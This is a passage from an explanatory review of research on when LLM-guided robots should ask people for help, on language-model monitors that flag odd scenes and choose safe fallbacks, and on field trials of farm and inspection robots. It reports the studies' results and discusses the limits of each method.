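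A higher target makes the robot ask more often. At 90%, the threshold is the ninth highest score, 0.12. The metal bowl now passes in the first case too, so the robot asks about an instruction that was clear. At 95%, nine calibration tasks are too few, so the robot would keep every option and always ask.

### What happened in the experiments

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. They set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials for each type of vague instruction. KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the other methods. It asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when the position was vague, as in "next to the green bowl".

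The experiments also used real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it knew. Another worked in an office kitchen, where its tasks included throwing away whichever item was rotten.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Cases in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
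| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action, not how well it carries that action out. The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time.

The robots asked often partly because the researchers made many of the instructions ambiguous, so these rates do not predict how often a robot would ask in a real home. They are more useful for comparing methods on the same tasks. A simpler method, which ranked the options and added them to the set until their scores reached a chosen total, asked in 81% of the kitchen cases to get the same share of correct plans.

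Some of KnowNo's successes were lucky. In one kitchen scene with two sodas and two drawers, the user asked for "the soda" to go in "the drawer". KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. This matched what the user meant, so it counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

### Reducing needless questions

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had the language model reason about an instruction before scoring the options. They first gave it 400 example tasks with the valid options marked and had it explain why those options were valid. For each new task, the program retrieved the three most similar examples and included them in the prompt.

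The test used GPT-4 on 200 written descriptions of kitchen tasks, some of which involved safety, with a target success rate of 85%. A trial was a success if the set of options included the action the user intended. The last column gives results for a version without conformal calibration, in which the set was GPT-4's own list of valid options.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
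|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Cases in which the robot asked | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear instructions that led to a question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Errors when the robot did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Sets with an option that did not fit the instruction | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |

The other conformal method improved on KnowNo mainly by asking fewer needless questions. Both methods acted wrongly without asking in about 8% of all cases, because KnowNo had a higher error rate when it acted without asking but did so less often.

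The direct version did better on all four kinds of error, but it has no guarantee. An operator whose own tests gave similar results might reasonably prefer it, since a guarantee of 85% matters little next to a measured 96.5% on similar tasks.

Training the language model to account for the threshold can also reduce questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalise the model during training when both the correct action and a rival action pass the threshold. They report smaller sets of candidate actions and fewer questions than with ordinary training.

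The scoring rule can also depend on context. In navigation, standard conformal calibration keeps a robot the same extra distance from every obstacle. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) instead use a small network to set this distance based on 20 features, such as the width of the passage, and then calibrate the result.

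In simulations with faulty sensing, robots reached their goal in 91.5% of trials with the learned distance, 87.8% with the fixed one and about 78% with neither. The learned distance lengthened paths by 4.5%, and the fixed one by 12.2%.

These robots never asked a person anything, so the study did not measure human help. A similar score could shrink a planner's set of actions so that it asks fewer questions, but some of that reduction might come from dropping correct actions. In a test with 100 types of image, the learned score cut the average set from 1.73 labels to 1.56, but the share of sets containing the correct label also fell, from 89.6% to 88.0%.

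### When none of the actions is good

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop this assumption by calibrating over the movements a robot arm can produce.

The arm's control network proposes ten sequences of movements. A second network predicts what the cameras would record during each one, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. The program merges duplicates, adds "none of the above" and uses conformal calibration to choose a set of these options. If the set has one action, the robot carries it out. If it has several options, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes control of the arm and corrects its movements, and the robot later trains on the corrections.

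Yuan and colleagues also calibrate more strictly than KnowNo, aiming to keep all acceptable actions rather than at least one. This makes the robot more likely to ask which drawer the user means instead of guessing.

A further step helps when the proposals are all alike. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. A model that compares only these proposals may confidently choose the right. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list the possible meanings of the instruction, estimate how likely each is, and combine them:

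P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning).

If the model assigns a 0.85 probability to the user being right-handed, the right-hand hole scores 0.85 and "none of the above" scores 0.15. If the threshold is 0.12, both options stay in the set, so the robot asks for help.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. The target was 85%. The arm received clear instructions in 20 trials and ambiguous ones in another 20.

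| Method | Success, clear | Success, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Control network alone | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated choice among proposals | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated choice with questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% |

The improvement from asking is plausible, but there were only 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, so each counts for five percentage points and the last improvement came from three trials. The robot also acted wrongly in four of the 20 trials after the training, up from two. Before the training, it had correctly asked for help in five trials, but these did not count as successes.

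With Yuan and colleagues' method, a person had to help during an average of 6% of the steps in the cup task. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several networks disagreed. In a harder task with a block and a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as a single step because answering is easier than steering an arm. If people take a while to read and answer, this understates how much help their method needs. The operator must also recalibrate after the training, because the robot's movements have changed.

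In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on whole tasks, so their failure count includes bad movements as well as bad choices. Their system estimates how much the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's, and asks the expert to supply the movement if the estimate is above a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks at each candidate value and count the failures. Suppose the limit is a 15% failure rate and two of 50 runs fail. If the true rate were 15%, two or fewer failures would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The test gets stricter as the number of candidate thresholds grows, because with more candidates it is more likely that one passes by luck. The system then uses the passing threshold that leads to the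 fewest requests for help.

In simulation, the system that could ask an expert for help had an average success rate 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than a similar system that never asked. It met the target in most but not all settings. Some improvement was to be expected because the expert did part of the work.

### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee requires the right action to be among the options. The option "not listed here" helps, but only if the text given to the language model describes everything relevant. If the robot's object detector misses the plastic bowl, the text mentions only one bowl, and nothing in it indicates that the user could mean another.

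The person must also answer correctly, as Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments. The kitchen robot asked in 67% of cases, so if people had answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans could have fallen from 87% to about 80%, below the target. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was an error of this kind. When a step in a plan has several acceptable actions, the proof requires the person to choose the one that the model ranked highest, but someone who is happy with either Coke or Sprite has no reason to do that.

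The guarantee also requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. Liang and colleagues tried KnowNo on 100 scenes with new objects and instructions. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 80% of scenes, below its 85% target, although it asked for help in 86%. With GPT-4, it met the target and asked in 61%. A five-point shortfall in 100 scenes could be chance, so this is weak evidence that the guarantee failed.

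A change in the mix of tasks also matters. On 200 clear instructions, KnowNo with GPT-4 succeeded 95% of the time but still asked for help on 36.5% of them. A household that mostly gives clear orders would find the questions tiresome and might start answering without reading them.

That could be dangerous, because the options may be unsafe. In tests with only safety-critical tasks, 64% of KnowNo's sets included an unsafe option. The size of the set also doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. KnowNo uses the same threshold for choosing between two colas as for choosing between a plastic and a metal bowl for the microwave. By the expected-cost reasoning set out earlier, the robot should ask about the bowls at a much lower level of doubt than about the colas.

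### Different causes need different questions

Several actions can pass the threshold because the instruction is ambiguous, the model is weak or something in the scene is abnormal. The scores may look the same in each case, but the most useful question for the robot to ask differs.

If the user says "the bowl" and there are two suitable bowls, only the user knows which one they want. The robot should offer both and let the user choose.

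A weak model can be unsure about an instruction that almost anyone would understand. If the user says that something on the counter is rotten, and the only things there are an apple and a bottle of water, asking which one to throw away wastes the user's time. When Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5, the model favoured options D and E over A and B, and the robot would have asked for help in 86% of the kitchen cases instead of 67%. Before asking the user, it would be better to try a stronger model, or the same model with the options in a different order. If reordering the options changes which ones the model keeps, the uncertainty probably doesn't come from the user's instruction.

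In an abnormal scene, every option the robot is considering may be wrong. Suppose smoke is coming from the microwave. A planner with no option for smoke might still split its score between the plastic and metal bowls, so the robot would ask the user which one to use. A user in the next room, unaware of the smoke, would say "plastic". The robot should instead report the smoke and ask whether to continue, or stop without asking if waiting is dangerous.

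KnowNo treats all these cases alike. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish types of uncertainty either, and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in critical systems. They do measure whether the robot asks the wrong question, such as offering Coke, Sprite and an apple to someone who wants a soda. Yuan and colleagues' method can distinguish an unclear instruction from a lack of skill, but it relies on correct predictions of outcomes and correct descriptions of them, and these are least likely to be correct in an abnormal scene.

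### How people choose from a set

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested how well people use such sets, though without robots. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The main experiment had 50 people in each of the nine groups.

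In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed suggestions or no help, but they were not consistently faster. People did worst when the sets were large. This was partly because those questions were harder, as participants without help also did worse on them.

The results also show that people fall well short of the perfect helper that KnowNo assumes. In the emotion task, about 92% of the sets contained the correct answer, but participants chose it only 59% of the time, so in at least a third of cases they were shown the correct answer and chose another. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about what a Reddit comment expresses. Even so, the model's first choice was right 67% of the time, so using it would have been more accurate than asking a person. The model's first choice was also more accurate than people with conformal sets in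 the task with names, but not in the one with photographs.

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as they had been told the set would contain the right answer. This suggests that their trust was reasonable on average, but does not show that they could tell which sets to reject. When the model was poor at recognising a type of object, its suggestions tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

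When a robot asks what its user wants, such as which drawer they meant, the user has an advantage over these participants because they already know the answer. A remote assistant who has to judge a fact from a video feed, such as whether a bus's signals are on, is in much the same position as the participants.

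## Language models that judge whether a scene is odd and choose a fallback

If a robot asks which bowl to put in a microwave that is smoking, it needs a monitor that can recognise smoke as a sign of danger. Engineers cannot list every strange thing a robot may meet. Some researchers therefore use language models as monitors, because these models have learned a great deal of general knowledge from text.

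A semantic anomaly is an anomaly that depends on what a scene means. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that met a maintenance truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car's software mistook them for working signals, so the car stopped too early. Trucks and traffic lights are both familiar, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects may miss the anomaly. The combination is odd because a traffic light on the back of a truck does not control traffic.

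Expected behaviour here is whatever a general language model judges reasonable, rather than a written rule or a record of what usually happens in one place. This approach comes closest to the informed judge in the hospital example, who would know what a fallen patient means.

### A fast check and a slow judgement

Large language models can take seconds to answer, which may be too slow for a flying drone. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that uses two models. A small model checks every scene for anything odd, and a large one assesses whether an odd scene is dangerous.

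An object detector first turns the camera image into a short text, such as "a drone on the red box". The small model converts this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system has already stored the embeddings of many scenes in which the robot worked normally. If e is the new embedding and e₁, e₂, … are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

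s(e) = −max (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. A new scene therefore gets a high score if it resembles none of the stored ones. Sinha and colleagues used the five most similar scenes instead of one in most of their tests.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores the stored scenes get when each is compared with all the others, so about 5% of normal scenes will raise an alarm. At ten checks a second, that could average one alarm every two seconds, although the alarms would probably come in bursts because successive scenes are so alike.

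An alarm at this stage only makes the robot more cautious and sends a question to the large model. That model reads the description of the scene and either lets the robot continue or picks a fallback, such as landing in a field, from a list.

### Keeping every fallback within reach

A fallback is useless if the robot flies past it before the language model's answer arrives. AESOP's controller therefore starts planning for this delay before any alarm occurs.

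Let x(t) be the drone's state at step t, including its position and speed, and u(t) the command it receives. A model of the drone's motion, f, gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Let Rᵢ be the region that the drone must reach for fallback i. K is the longest time the large model should need, and T is the length of each plan, both counted in steps. The controller continually calculates a normal plan, numbered 0, and one plan for each fallback. These plans must meet three conditions:

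- xⁱ(t+T+1) is in Rᵢ, so every fallback plan reaches its region in time.
- uⁱ(t) = u⁰(t), so the next command suits the normal plan and all the fallbacks.
- uⁱ(t+k) = uʲ(t+k) for k from 0 to K, so all the fallback plans start with the same commands and separate only after the answer is due.

After an alarm, the controller keeps the same list of fallbacks and counts K and T down at each step. The drone usually slows down, because flying on at full speed would put some of the fallbacks out of reach.

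In simulation, Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model to answer and 4 seconds for the whole plan, which leaves 2.5 seconds to reach safety after the answer. Suppose a drone is flying at 2.5 metres per second when the alarm sounds, with a field 2 metres behind it and a car park 5 metres ahead. It can cover at most 4 metres in those 2.5 seconds. If it keeps its speed while it waits for the answer, it flies 3.75 metres and ends up 5.75 metres from the field, too far to reach it. If it moves forward between 1 and 2 metres instead, it can still reach either place.

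Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within T+1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that at least one fallback is reachable at the start, that f is accurate, that the drone can stay in each region indefinitely, and that the answer arrives within K steps. The proof doesn't guarantee that the large model chooses well, or that it has more than one reachable fallback to choose from.

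### How well the two stages worked

The largest test of the fast check used 18,400 written descriptions of what a flying taxi might encounter. A small embedding model with 110 million parameters correctly classified 93% of the scenes as normal or anomalous. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned step by step. The small model had an advantage because it could compare each scene with a store of normal ones, while GPT-4 had only its general knowledge. For example, a flock of birds is hard to classify without knowing that single birds are normal on this route but flocks are not.

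General knowledge was more useful for deciding which anomalies were dangerous. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did so for 82% and 28%, though both models are now old.

In 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP always got the drone to the region the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay in answering succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that considered fallbacks only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The simulations did not test whether the model had chosen the right region.

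Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. In one flight they put a second drone on the box, and in another they also blocked the alternative landing place. The drone diverted correctly both times. When they put an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, the fast check raised an alarm, but the language model let the landing continue.

On the drone's computer, detecting the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason about a scene, so the researchers used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds but had been less accurate in the flying-taxi test. They set K, the time allowed for an answer, at 4.3 seconds because 95% of 500 trial answers had arrived by then. About one answer in 20 could come too late for the guarantee to apply, though none did in these flights.

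The fast check's accuracy depends heavily on the object detector. The researchers first corrected the detector's mistakes by hand and tested the check on simulated driving scenes, which included trucks carrying traffic lights and billboards showing stop signs. The best text-based version caught 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal scenes. Without these corrections, average accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, partly because the detector often described the simulator's genuine stop signs as images of stop signs.

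New surroundings also caused false alarms. On routes missing from the stored scenes, the text-based check flagged 19% of normal scenes. A version that compared images directly flagged 57%, because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery as well as to odd combinations of objects.

Suppose the fast check flags 95% of dangerous scenes and 5% of normal ones, and the slow model then orders a fallback for 89% of the flagged scenes that are dangerous and 10% of those that are harmless. Together, they would react to about 85% of dangerous scenes and 0.5% of normal ones. If one scene in 10,000 were dangerous, a million scenes would produce about 85 justified fallbacks and 5,000 needless ones. The rates come from different tests, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that fallbacks must be safe and cause little disruption when triggered by mistake.

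### Working out the dangers in advance

AESOP's fallback regions were fixed, and its planner did not check whether a region had become dangerous, so a drone might divert to a burning roof. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, a system that does most of the slow reasoning before an alarm.

During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. For each danger, the system sets a threshold from descriptions of safe scenes, and treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to the danger than nearly all of those are. In one test, this let a walking robot accept a ladder but avoid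 a person standing on one.

Finding landing places took about 5.8 seconds on the drone, and listing dangers took between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took about 0.01 seconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds.

Ganai and colleagues compared their method with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. They used written driving scenes and data from the walking robot in a room under construction. In each cell below, the first number is the share of unsafe scenes caught, and the second is the share of safe scenes wrongly flagged.

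| Method | Driving scenes | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| List of dangers, OpenAI embeddings | 83%, 2% | 51%, 18% |
| List of dangers, Voyage embeddings | 81%, 2% | 59%, 13% |
| List of dangers, Qwen2 embeddings | 65%, 10% | 82%, 2% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 100%, 77% | 89%, 60% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 73%, 7% | 95%, 20% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 88%, 15% | 100%, 30% |

The list of dangers usually led to far fewer false alarms, and Ganai and colleagues suggest that the models asked directly read too much into the descriptions. But the best embedding model for driving was the worst for the walking robot. An operator would have to choose a model before knowing which works best at the site, so the best figure in each column somewhat overstates the performance they could expect.

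When Ganai and colleagues asked models for up to 50 dangers, accuracy generally rose and then levelled off, even though longer lists might be expected to cause more false alarms. For example, if each of ten dangers wrongly flagged 5% of safe scenes and the errors never overlapped, half of all safe scenes would raise an alarm. One of the models' lists, for a city drone, included "Toxic Gas Leak" but also "Parked Vehicle".

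In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe landing plan more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party, and another that avoided every object often found no path. FORTRESS assumes that its landing places do not move and that each danger has a fixed radius, which poorly describes smoke in a strong wind.

### A boat that chooses a path while its operator takes over

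*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-stage idea to boats that a person supervises from shore. The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships requires a ship outside its normal operating conditions to enter a prepared fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control at once. The paper's system, Semantic Lookout, chooses what the boat does until the operator takes control.

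After an alarm, the software marks as many as 15 short, straight, numbered paths on the camera image, each over open water and clear of obstacles. A vision-language model then chooses one of the paths or has the boat hold its position. If the model's response is late or in the wrong format, or if there is no clear path, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator. In tests with three votes, the boat also does this when all three differ. The boat moves at only one knot, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

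The offline test used 40 harbour scenes. Twenty were real photographs of people in the water or of diver-down flags, which warn of divers below. The other 20 were photographs to which an AI image editor had added fires or warning signs. The model's choices matched people's judgements more often than simple rules based on distance and direction did, and in the fire scenes it moved the boat further from the flames. All 40 scenes contained a hazard, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. The researchers also ran the whole sequence once on a real boat.

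This work suggests that language models can be fast enough for use on boats. Models that answered in under ten seconds understood the scenes nearly as well as slower ones, and Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take over an inland vessel, even in simple situations. A boat at one knot travels about 5 metres in ten seconds. A ten-second delay would be far too long for a car on a freeway, unless the car had already begun to slow down safely.

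### Language models on driving scenes

Loukas and colleagues tested four language models on 12 real scenes that had confused self-driving cars. The models took descriptions from an object detector, classified each scene as normal or anomalous, and output a confidence level. For a truck carrying traffic lights, confidence was 85% for two models, 60% for one and 18% for the other. For a police officer directing traffic by hand, the figures were 85%, 82%, 10% and 5%.

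The test had no normal scenes, so a model that called everything an anomaly would have scored perfectly. It was also easier than real driving, because the researchers gave the object detector phrases describing the anomalies, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". The detector only had to match these phrases to the picture, but on the road nobody would have written them beforehand.

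More structured questions seem to help. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) tested 33 vision-language models and had them examine a scene in four layers: the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the environment. This method achieved 89.6% recall and 88.0% accuracy. A small model, trained further on labelled driving images, achieved 90.8% recall and 93.8% accuracy. If half the test images were anomalies, the false alarm rate on normal images would be about 14% with the structured questions and 3% with the trained model. Neither method had yet run on a moving vehicle.

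In *SENSE-VAD* (2026), Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz examine anomalies that depend on how people relate to one another, such as a child running away from a parent. They made most of the scenes in a driving simulator and staged a few real ones with adults. For each type of anomaly, they made a matching normal scene, such as a child walking calmly beside a parent. Researchers can use these pairs to check whether a detector responds to the relationship or just to the presence of a child.

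The researchers tested 11 existing video anomaly detectors, some of them based on language models. Detectors that did well on unusual movement did worse on these social scenes, and the researchers call the problem unsolved. They also cite DriveBench, an earlier test in which vision-language models often answered driving questions about as well without the images as with them. A model that relies on general expectations instead of the images could easily miss what is odd about the scene in front of the car.

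Nguyen and colleagues cite Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes to argue that fixing one type of scene at a time cannot cover everything a car will meet. That is a good reason to want a general monitor, but their results suggest that the models they tested were not yet good enough for the job.

### Lists of failures from a robot's own logs

A monitor can also learn what to look for from past failures. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, derive a list of common failure types from recordings. (A different Gupta wrote about open problems in robotic anomaly detection.) A vision-language model examines selected frames from before and after each failure and suggests a cause. A language model then groups the causes into types, such as rear-end collisions caused by following too closely, and assigns each recording to one or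 more of them. Recordings that fit no type remain separate, since they may show a new problem.

The researchers tried this on kitchen robots, dashboard videos of car crashes and robots moving through offices. Experts had recorded the causes of the kitchen robots' failures. The best model's explanation matched theirs in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones, as judged by another language model. Some entries on the resulting list may therefore describe the wrong cause.

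Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal report that giving the list to a monitor improved its warnings while the robot was running. This is plausible, because if the list shows that a robot often drops pots, the monitor can check its grip. But logs of failures do not show how often the same conditions were harmless. A robot that drops pots mainly near the sink may also carry hundreds past it safely, and the monitor needs examples of both to avoid needless alarms. A list from logs also leaves out dangers the robot has not met. A list of imagined dangers, like the one in FORTRESS, could add these.

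### Trying again, and when to give up

After detecting a failure, a robot arm can often correct it without human help. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a vision-language model that takes control of a simulated arm every ten steps, checks for a failure, makes a corrective movement if necessary and returns control to the arm's usual model. This raised success rates by 8 percentage points with one robot model and 4 with another.

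*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a longer loop in which the system pauses the robot, works out what went wrong, changes the next movement and checks the result. If something blocks the camera's view of an important detail, the system counts the answer as unknown and looks again, up to a set limit. For example, the robot needs to correct its movement if the filter is not in the cup, but it needs a better view if the system cannot tell.

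The researchers tested recovery on a real robot making filter coffee. When the robot failed at one of two steps with the filter, simply trying again succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at the first step and 8 of 100 at the second. Adding a small network that took the failed attempt into account raised these figures to 94 and 82. This is strong evidence for changing the movement before trying again, but weaker evidence about language models, because the coffee test did not use the full system of diagnosis and instructions. The full system ran in simulation, where it raised the share of household tasks completed from 40.6% to 45.4%.

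A robot also needs a limit on how many times it retries. Suppose retrying can never fix half of all failed grasps, and each retry has an 80% chance of fixing the other half. The first retry then has a 40% chance of working. Each failure makes it more likely that the cause is one retrying cannot fix, so the chance falls to 13% for the second retry and 3% for the third. Unless something changes between attempts, the robot should probably abort after one or two retries and ask for help. It also needs a plan for aborting safely. For example, a robot holding a kettle of hot water should put it down before it stops.

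### Fixed responses or a free choice

The patrol robot in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* chose its responses from a table. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each image, and the software searched the caption for keywords. The robot sounded a siren and sent a notification if the caption mentioned a firearm, gave a warning and sent an alert for a fight, planned a new path for an obstruction, and reported a spill and took a detour. If the software found no keywords, the robot carried on.

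With a table like this, engineers can test every response in advance, and the same keyword always has the same effect. But a keyword carries little information about context. The researchers staged hazards by placing large printed pictures along the robot's route, and counted the robot's response as correct when it treated them as real. On patrol, the same behaviour could lead a robot to sound its siren at a film poster. Several scenes in the test by Loukas and colleagues involved this mistake, with a car's software taking a printed stop sign or a printed road for a real one.

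The table did not make the robot respond quickly either, because most of the delay came before the lookup. The time from image to response ranged from 2.5 to 25.2 seconds. In a separate measurement that included starting the software, the average delay was 20 seconds and the longest was 51 seconds. At the longer delays, the warning usually came after the robot had acted.

A model with a free choice of fallback can take context into account, but may suggest something the robot cannot do or answer differently when the question changes slightly. Sinha and colleagues had to describe the robot and its task in every question because asking only whether an object was anomalous did not work. Christensen and colleagues repeated the question and took a vote, which reduces random variation but does not help if the wording misleads the model in the same way every time.

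A language model can also react to a hazard that does not exist. Loukas and colleagues report that their object detector sometimes detected objects that were not there, and a language model that reads only the detector's text cannot identify these errors. If the model also received the image, it could check the text against it, though it could still misread the image.

Missing physical detail is harder to fix. *MAIA* (2026) points out that existing monitors for robot arms, including those that use language models, seldom represent contact and force. A plug jammed in its socket may look the same as one sliding in. *MAIA* combines camera images and planned movements with readings from a force sensor. Text also tends to lose movement. In the California traffic break, a description that lists police cars on a freeway leaves out the weaving that signalled human drivers to stay behind them.

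Some designs combine fixed responses with ones generated when needed. In *FrankenBot* (2025), by Wang, Li and colleagues, a large vision-language model writes simple checks and responses for predictable problems, such as a dropped object, before a robot arm starts its task. If these are not enough, a small model on the robot rearranges the remaining steps. The large model makes a new plan only if that fails. Most tasks need just one call to the large model.

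If a machine can hurt someone, it is probably best for now to let the language model choose only among actions that other software has checked, as AESOP and Semantic Lookout do. The model can still misjudge the scene, but it cannot invent a path that runs a boat onto the rocks. Known emergencies should keep their fixed responses, because a robot that detects someone in its path should brake without waiting for a language model to assess the scene.

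## The record of robots on farms, in plants, in factories and under water

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on photographs, in simulators or in short demonstrations. A robot that works for hours or weeks also meets weeds, overheating computers and staff who forget to load parts. Records of such work are a better guide to how often alarms are false and which problems raise none, but they differ in strength:

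- **Live detector.** The detector runs while the robot works, and its alarms change what the robot does. This tests the response as well as the alarm, although stopping a robot hides what would have happened next.
- **Replayed recordings.** Researchers feed recordings from real work to the detector afterwards. The conditions are real and the outcome is known, but the alarms come too late to help.
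- **Staged faults.** Researchers cause the faults themselves. They know exactly how many there were, but they also chose which ones to include and how often.
- **Intervention logs.** Staff write down each time they had to step in. A log covers unexpected problems, but only those that somebody noticed, and it does not test a detector.

### A farm robot that checks its planned path

TerraSentia is a small four-wheeled robot that drives between rows of maize and measures the plants. Leaves often cover its camera or lidar, so a detector that flagged unusual sensor readings would often raise false alarms. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector, PAAD, that instead predicts whether the robot's planned path will end in failure. The paper defines a failure as any state from which the robot cannot continue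 along its row without human help.

PAAD draws the planned path on a blank image, as it would appear from the robot's camera. A neural network combines this drawing with the camera image and lidar readings to estimate the probability of failure at ten points along the path, up to 1.8 metres ahead. The training data came from ordinary field tests, in which a person switched off automatic driving after each failure and returned the robot to the middle of the row.

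The anomaly score is a weighted average of the ten probabilities:

s = (y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + … + γ⁹y₉) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹).

Here y₀ is the probability of failure at the nearest point, y₉ is the probability at the farthest, and γ gives distant points less weight. PAAD checks the path ten times a second and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5 three times in a row.

The averaging shortens the warning. Suppose the network predicts with certainty that the robot will fail from some position onwards. Even if all ten points counted equally, the score would pass 0.5 only when more than half of them lay beyond that position. The failure would then be at most 0.8 metres away, which the robot would cover in 1.3 seconds at 0.6 metres per second. Waiting for the second and third high scores takes 0.2 seconds off that warning.

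Ji and colleagues tested PAAD and three other detectors on recordings of 1.3 km of driving, during which people had to rescue the robot 11 times. Each cell below shows the number of failures detected, followed by the number of false detections.

| Detector | Common field, 750 m, 3 failures | Weedy field, 550 m, 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| PAAD | 3, 1 | 7, 8 |
| Network using camera, lidar and steering commands | 3, 7 | 6, 19 |
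| Network using camera and steering commands | 3, 20 | 8, over 40 |
| Rule that flags a mostly blocked lidar view | 2, 10 | 2, over 40 |

PAAD was clearly the best of the four overall. One of the others caught every failure but made far more false detections. Eight failures are too few to measure recall well, because a detector that catches only half of all failures could still catch seven of eight by luck.

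If the robot drove at 0.6 metres per second, its set speed in earlier recordings, PAAD would have raised about three false alarms an hour in the common field and 31 an hour in the weedy one. Nearly half of its alarms in the weedy field were correct, but only because the robot failed so often there, about once every 70 metres.

PAAD's mistakes mostly involved dense weeds or near misses, in which the robot drifted to the edge of the row and then recovered. A farmer might welcome some of those near-miss alarms. The test was a replay, so it did not show whether the robot could have stopped in time or found a way past the weeds. Ji and colleagues consider false detections unavoidable when leaves block both the camera and the lidar, and suggest that the robot could move to get a better view. Moving would be a good first response to most of PAAD's alarms, because nobody would have to walk out to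 the field.

### An inspection robot at a test facility and a fusion reactor

AutoInspect is software that sends a robot round an industrial site on a schedule to take photographs and readings. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024), in *AutoInspect*, report two long trials with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site in Oxfordshire. The first was at a robotics test facility, an easier setting than a working plant. The second was in the hall of the JET fusion reactor, where construction and maintenance work was under way.

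If something blocked its route, the robot planned another one, and if its battery ran low, it cancelled its other work and went to charge. Staff dealt with all other problems and logged each intervention, which they defined as any change a person made to the system's state. Minor interventions were part of normal use or dealt with faults that did not affect the robot's work. Serious ones included restarting a small part of the software, and fatal ones meant restarting all of it or the hardware.

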